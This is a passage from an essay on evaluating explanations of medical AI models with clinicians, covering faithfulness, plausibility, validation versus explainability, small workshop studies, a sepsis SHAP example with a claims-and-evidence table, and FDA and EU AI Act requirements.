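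The order of their tests is a mistake, though. They describe a heatmap that highlights patient information in the background of an image because a flawed model relies on it. This heatmap is faithful but implausible, so it would fail the second test before anyone checked its faithfulness, and the developers might never learn about the flaw. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) takes a better approach by making faithfulness a prerequisite and leaving clinicians to judge plausibility case by case to catch the model's errors.

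Success in phase I predicts little about phase II, which counts against the staged view. For example, the saliency maps that Jin and colleagues chose for their faithfulness barely helped the neurosurgeons.

The other is that researchers who are allowed to stop early usually do. The 2019 review found that explanation methods for glioma imaging had received little or no evaluation. When Jin and colleagues later reported their own experiment with neurosurgeons, they still knew of no earlier phase II study of AI assistance in neuro-oncology. A drug company has a strong reason to continue after phase I because it can't yet sell the drug, but a research group can publish at that point and move on to another method. Staging is a sound rule for what one paper may claim, but nobody finds out which explanations help if every team stops at the same stage.

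### Validating the model instead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) doubt that the later phases are worth reaching. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, they argue that current methods are unlikely to build justified trust or reduce bias in clinicians' decisions about individual patients. They would put the effort into validating models rigorously, on data like the training data and on data from elsewhere. *Trust and accuracy*, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's report of a talk by Ghassemi, does recommend using explanations outside the consultation, to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

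*In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* adds that people find it hard not to read an explanation as causal. A doctor might then accept a prediction because its explanation confirms their existing beliefs, or reject a good model because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge. The paper argues that trust should rest on validation and on impact studies, which measure whether a model improves decisions.

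The broadest criticism comes from Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), a group of about fifty researchers that includes Ghassemi. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* covers explanations that a separate method produces after training and that are meant to build users' trust, but not models that are understandable by design. They propose that qualified experts check a system's outputs against real outcomes and certify its performance. They point out that doctors have safely used acetaminophen (paracetamol) for decades without fully understanding how it works. They also argue that a faithful explanation can be useless. For example, a radiologist who has found a breast lesion and is deciding whether to order a biopsy learns nothing from a heatmap that highlights the same lesion.

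Some of their other arguments are weaker. When discussing the counterproductive effects of transparency, they cite the drop in accuracy among clinicians in Jabbour's study, who saw a biased model's advice with saliency maps. But accuracy dropped at least as much without the maps, so the biased advice caused the drop.

Afroogh and colleagues also argue that explaining one model with a simpler one is self-defeating. If the simpler model matches the original completely, the original was already understandable, and if it doesn't, a third model is needed to explain the mismatch, then a fourth, and so on without end. The second half of this argument doesn't follow. A street map leaves out most of a city, but its users don't need another map to explain it. They only need to know what it leaves out and how accurate the rest is, and researchers can test an incomplete explanation for the same two things.

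Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) answer this line of criticism in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. They call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy, since every medical model needs thorough validation whether or not anyone explains it. Clinical trials are also slow and expensive, so developers should discard implausible models before starting one. For example, a SHAP chart might show that a sepsis model relies mainly on whether a doctor has ordered a lactate test. The model would then be detecting the doctor's suspicion instead of the disease, and the developers could fix this before enrolling patients.

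They add that the case against explaining individual predictions is strongest for images. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a doctor who sees a highlighted kidney can't tell whether the model recognised a kidney. A glucose level has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason for a prediction. The number shown beside a feature in an explanation is less clear. In the QCancer experiment, most people could pick out the most important feature but could not say what its percentage meant.

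Cinà and colleagues make a good case for giving explanations to developers, a use Ghassemi already accepts. Their case for showing explanations to doctors depends on doctors using them to catch errors, and only a study with doctors can establish whether they do.

Validation is not an easy alternative either. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine learning studies in leading medical informatics journals include external validation, which tests a model on data from another source. Even a well-validated model has completed only phase I, because nobody has yet used it to make a decision. An impact study needs clinicians working with and without the model's advice. A developer who gives up on explanations therefore still needs a clinician study, though with one fewer arm.

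### What a few clinicians can add

A team that can't recruit a hundred clinicians may still be able to recruit eight. *FUTURE-AI* (2021), a set of guidelines for AI in medical imaging, advises developers to involve clinicians early in the design to discuss what they need from an explanation. Interviews can reveal what clinicians already know and what they would do with the information. Workshops give people from different professions a chance to disagree. In think-aloud sessions, researchers can hear misreadings as they happen. A pilot tests the cases, instructions and software before a larger study.

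Small groups are good at finding common problems. If a misreading affects a share p of clinicians, the chance that at least one of n participants will make it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A study with eight participants has about a 94% chance of revealing a misreading that affects 30% of clinicians, but only a 34% chance of revealing one that affects 5%. If none of the eight misreads the chart, that is still weak evidence of safety, because the true share of clinicians who would misread it could be as high as about 31%.

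The workshops that Alattal and colleagues ran for the UK regulator, the MHRA, show that this kind of work can find faults that tests of faithfulness miss. Besides LIME charts, the group looked at two versions of a counterfactual explanation of heart attack risk. The original plotted the decision paths of every tree in the model, and the group found it overwhelming. A simplified version with one bar per feature was easier to read, but it still suggested changes that no patient can make, such as being younger or never having had a disease. A developer could fix that fault in a day, but no test of faithfulness would have found it, because the model's output would change if the patient were younger.

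The group also saw the case of a patient whom the model had wrongly classified as high-risk with 97% confidence, for reasons that made clinical sense. This showed the developers that they could not detect such an error from the model's confidence or its explanation.

The pilot that followed was easy to organise, because its patient records were synthetic and, according to an official UK decision tool for health research, it did not need ethical approval. But the records included only one high-risk patient whom the model had missed. Clinicians accepted the model's wrong answer for that patient, which shows that over-reliance on the model can happen, but one case is too few to estimate how often.

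Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues (2026) describe a longer process in *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI*. They selected 31 people at Geneva University Hospitals for six workshops of about an hour each. The group included 11 health professionals, four patient representatives and three medical students, and between 20 and 29 people attended each workshop.

1. Participants wrote down what they liked and disliked about AI and what they would want to know about it.
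2. They sorted possible requirements into essential, useful and accessory.
3. They scored the minimum transparency they would accept in five situations, from a public chatbot to a tool that recommends treatment.
4. They scored the same situations again after a briefing of up to 20 minutes on what explanation methods can and cannot do.
5. Lawyers answered questions about matters such as liability and consent.
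6. Participants voted on specific features that a hospital could build.

In the sorting exercise, 84% of participants said the ability to request human review of an automated decision was essential, while 68% said the same of an explanation of the factors behind it. The minimum transparency they demanded was about 6.5 out of 10 for the public chatbot and more than 7.7 for treatment recommendations. The briefing gave participants a better understanding of the methods but did not reassure them or substantially change what they asked for. Average scores changed by at most 0.25 points, far less than the usual differences between participants.

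A hospital could use such results to decide what to build first. For the sepsis model, they suggest providing a way to call a senior doctor before refining the SHAP chart, but they don't show that either feature would improve care. Bjelogrlic and colleagues acknowledge that they worked at one site with volunteers who were probably curious about AI, and that they recorded stated preferences instead of how people relied on a system. The sepsis dosing experiment showed that stated preferences are a poor substitute for a test. Thinking aloud may also change what people prefer, so researchers should use it to find misreadings and not to predict behaviour.

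### A sepsis paper without clinicians

Suppose a team trains the sepsis model from the emergency department example on 20,000 patients' records and tests it on patients from a second hospital. It prints SHAP charts for three patients and recruits no clinicians. The draft abstract ends: "Our explainable model gives clinicians trustworthy insights that support better treatment decisions."

That sentence combines several claims, and each needs different evidence.

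| Claim | Evidence needed | Are clinicians needed? |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful:** the values reflect what the model computed | The values change when the team randomises the model, they reveal a planted cause that the model demonstrably uses, and they pass a removal test suited to the claim | No |
| **Stable:** the same patient gets the same explanation | Repeated runs give nearly identical values, and tiny changes in a measurement don't reorder the chart unless the model's behaviour changes too | No |
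| **Plausible:** the reasons agree with medical knowledge | Clinicians judge charts for randomly chosen patients, including some for whom the model is wrong | A few |
| **Understandable:** doctors read the chart correctly | Emergency doctors answer questions about what the values mean, and do much better than guessing | A few to find misreadings, more to estimate how common they are |
| **Improves decisions:** doctors do better with the chart | Emergency doctors make decisions with the same risk score, with and without the chart, in cases that include enough wrong scores | Often about 100, even if each works in both arms |

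The team's test at the second hospital supports a claim about the model's accuracy but none of the claims in the table. Three printed charts don't support any of those claims either, especially if the team picked them because they looked sensible. The team has little excuse for skipping the tests of faithfulness and stability, which need only the model and some records. It should also print charts for randomly chosen patients and include some of the model's mistakes.

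After running those tests, the team could end the abstract: "For each patient, SHAP values show how much each measurement raised or lowered the model's output." The limitations section could then say:

> We did not test these explanations with clinicians. Our tests indicate that the SHAP values depend on what the model has learned and change little when we repeat the calculation. We do not know whether emergency doctors would read the values correctly or make better decisions with them than with the risk score alone. The values describe the model and do not identify the causes of a patient's illness. Before a hospital shows them to doctors, researchers should compare decisions made with and without them, including cases where the risk score is wrong.

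If the team has run no tests, it must delete the second sentence and state that it ran none. Stating a limitation doesn't correct a title or abstract that claims the opposite, since many people read nothing else. Writing that the explanations "may help clinicians" is acceptable only if the paper presents this as an untested hypothesis. The word "interpretable" needs the same care, because readers will assume that someone has successfully interpreted the output.

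Lago and colleagues propose a scorecard that would make such omissions easier to see. It lists an explanation's audience, task, known failures, validation method and test results. The sepsis team would have to leave the entry for usefulness blank.

### What the law requires

FDA staff proposed the scorecard, but it is not an FDA rule and sets no pass marks. American law does address users' understanding in one respect. Since 2016, it has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify.

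For products that do count as devices, the FDA has not generally required an explanation of each output as a condition of approval. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* notes that a substantial proportion of the AI devices the FDA had cleared or approved used black-box models. It warns against requiring explanations for such models, because the explanations would have to come from methods applied after training.

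The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, stay alert to over-reliance and override its output. The Act does not prescribe SHAP or any other method, or require a comparison of decisions with and without an explanation.

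These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.
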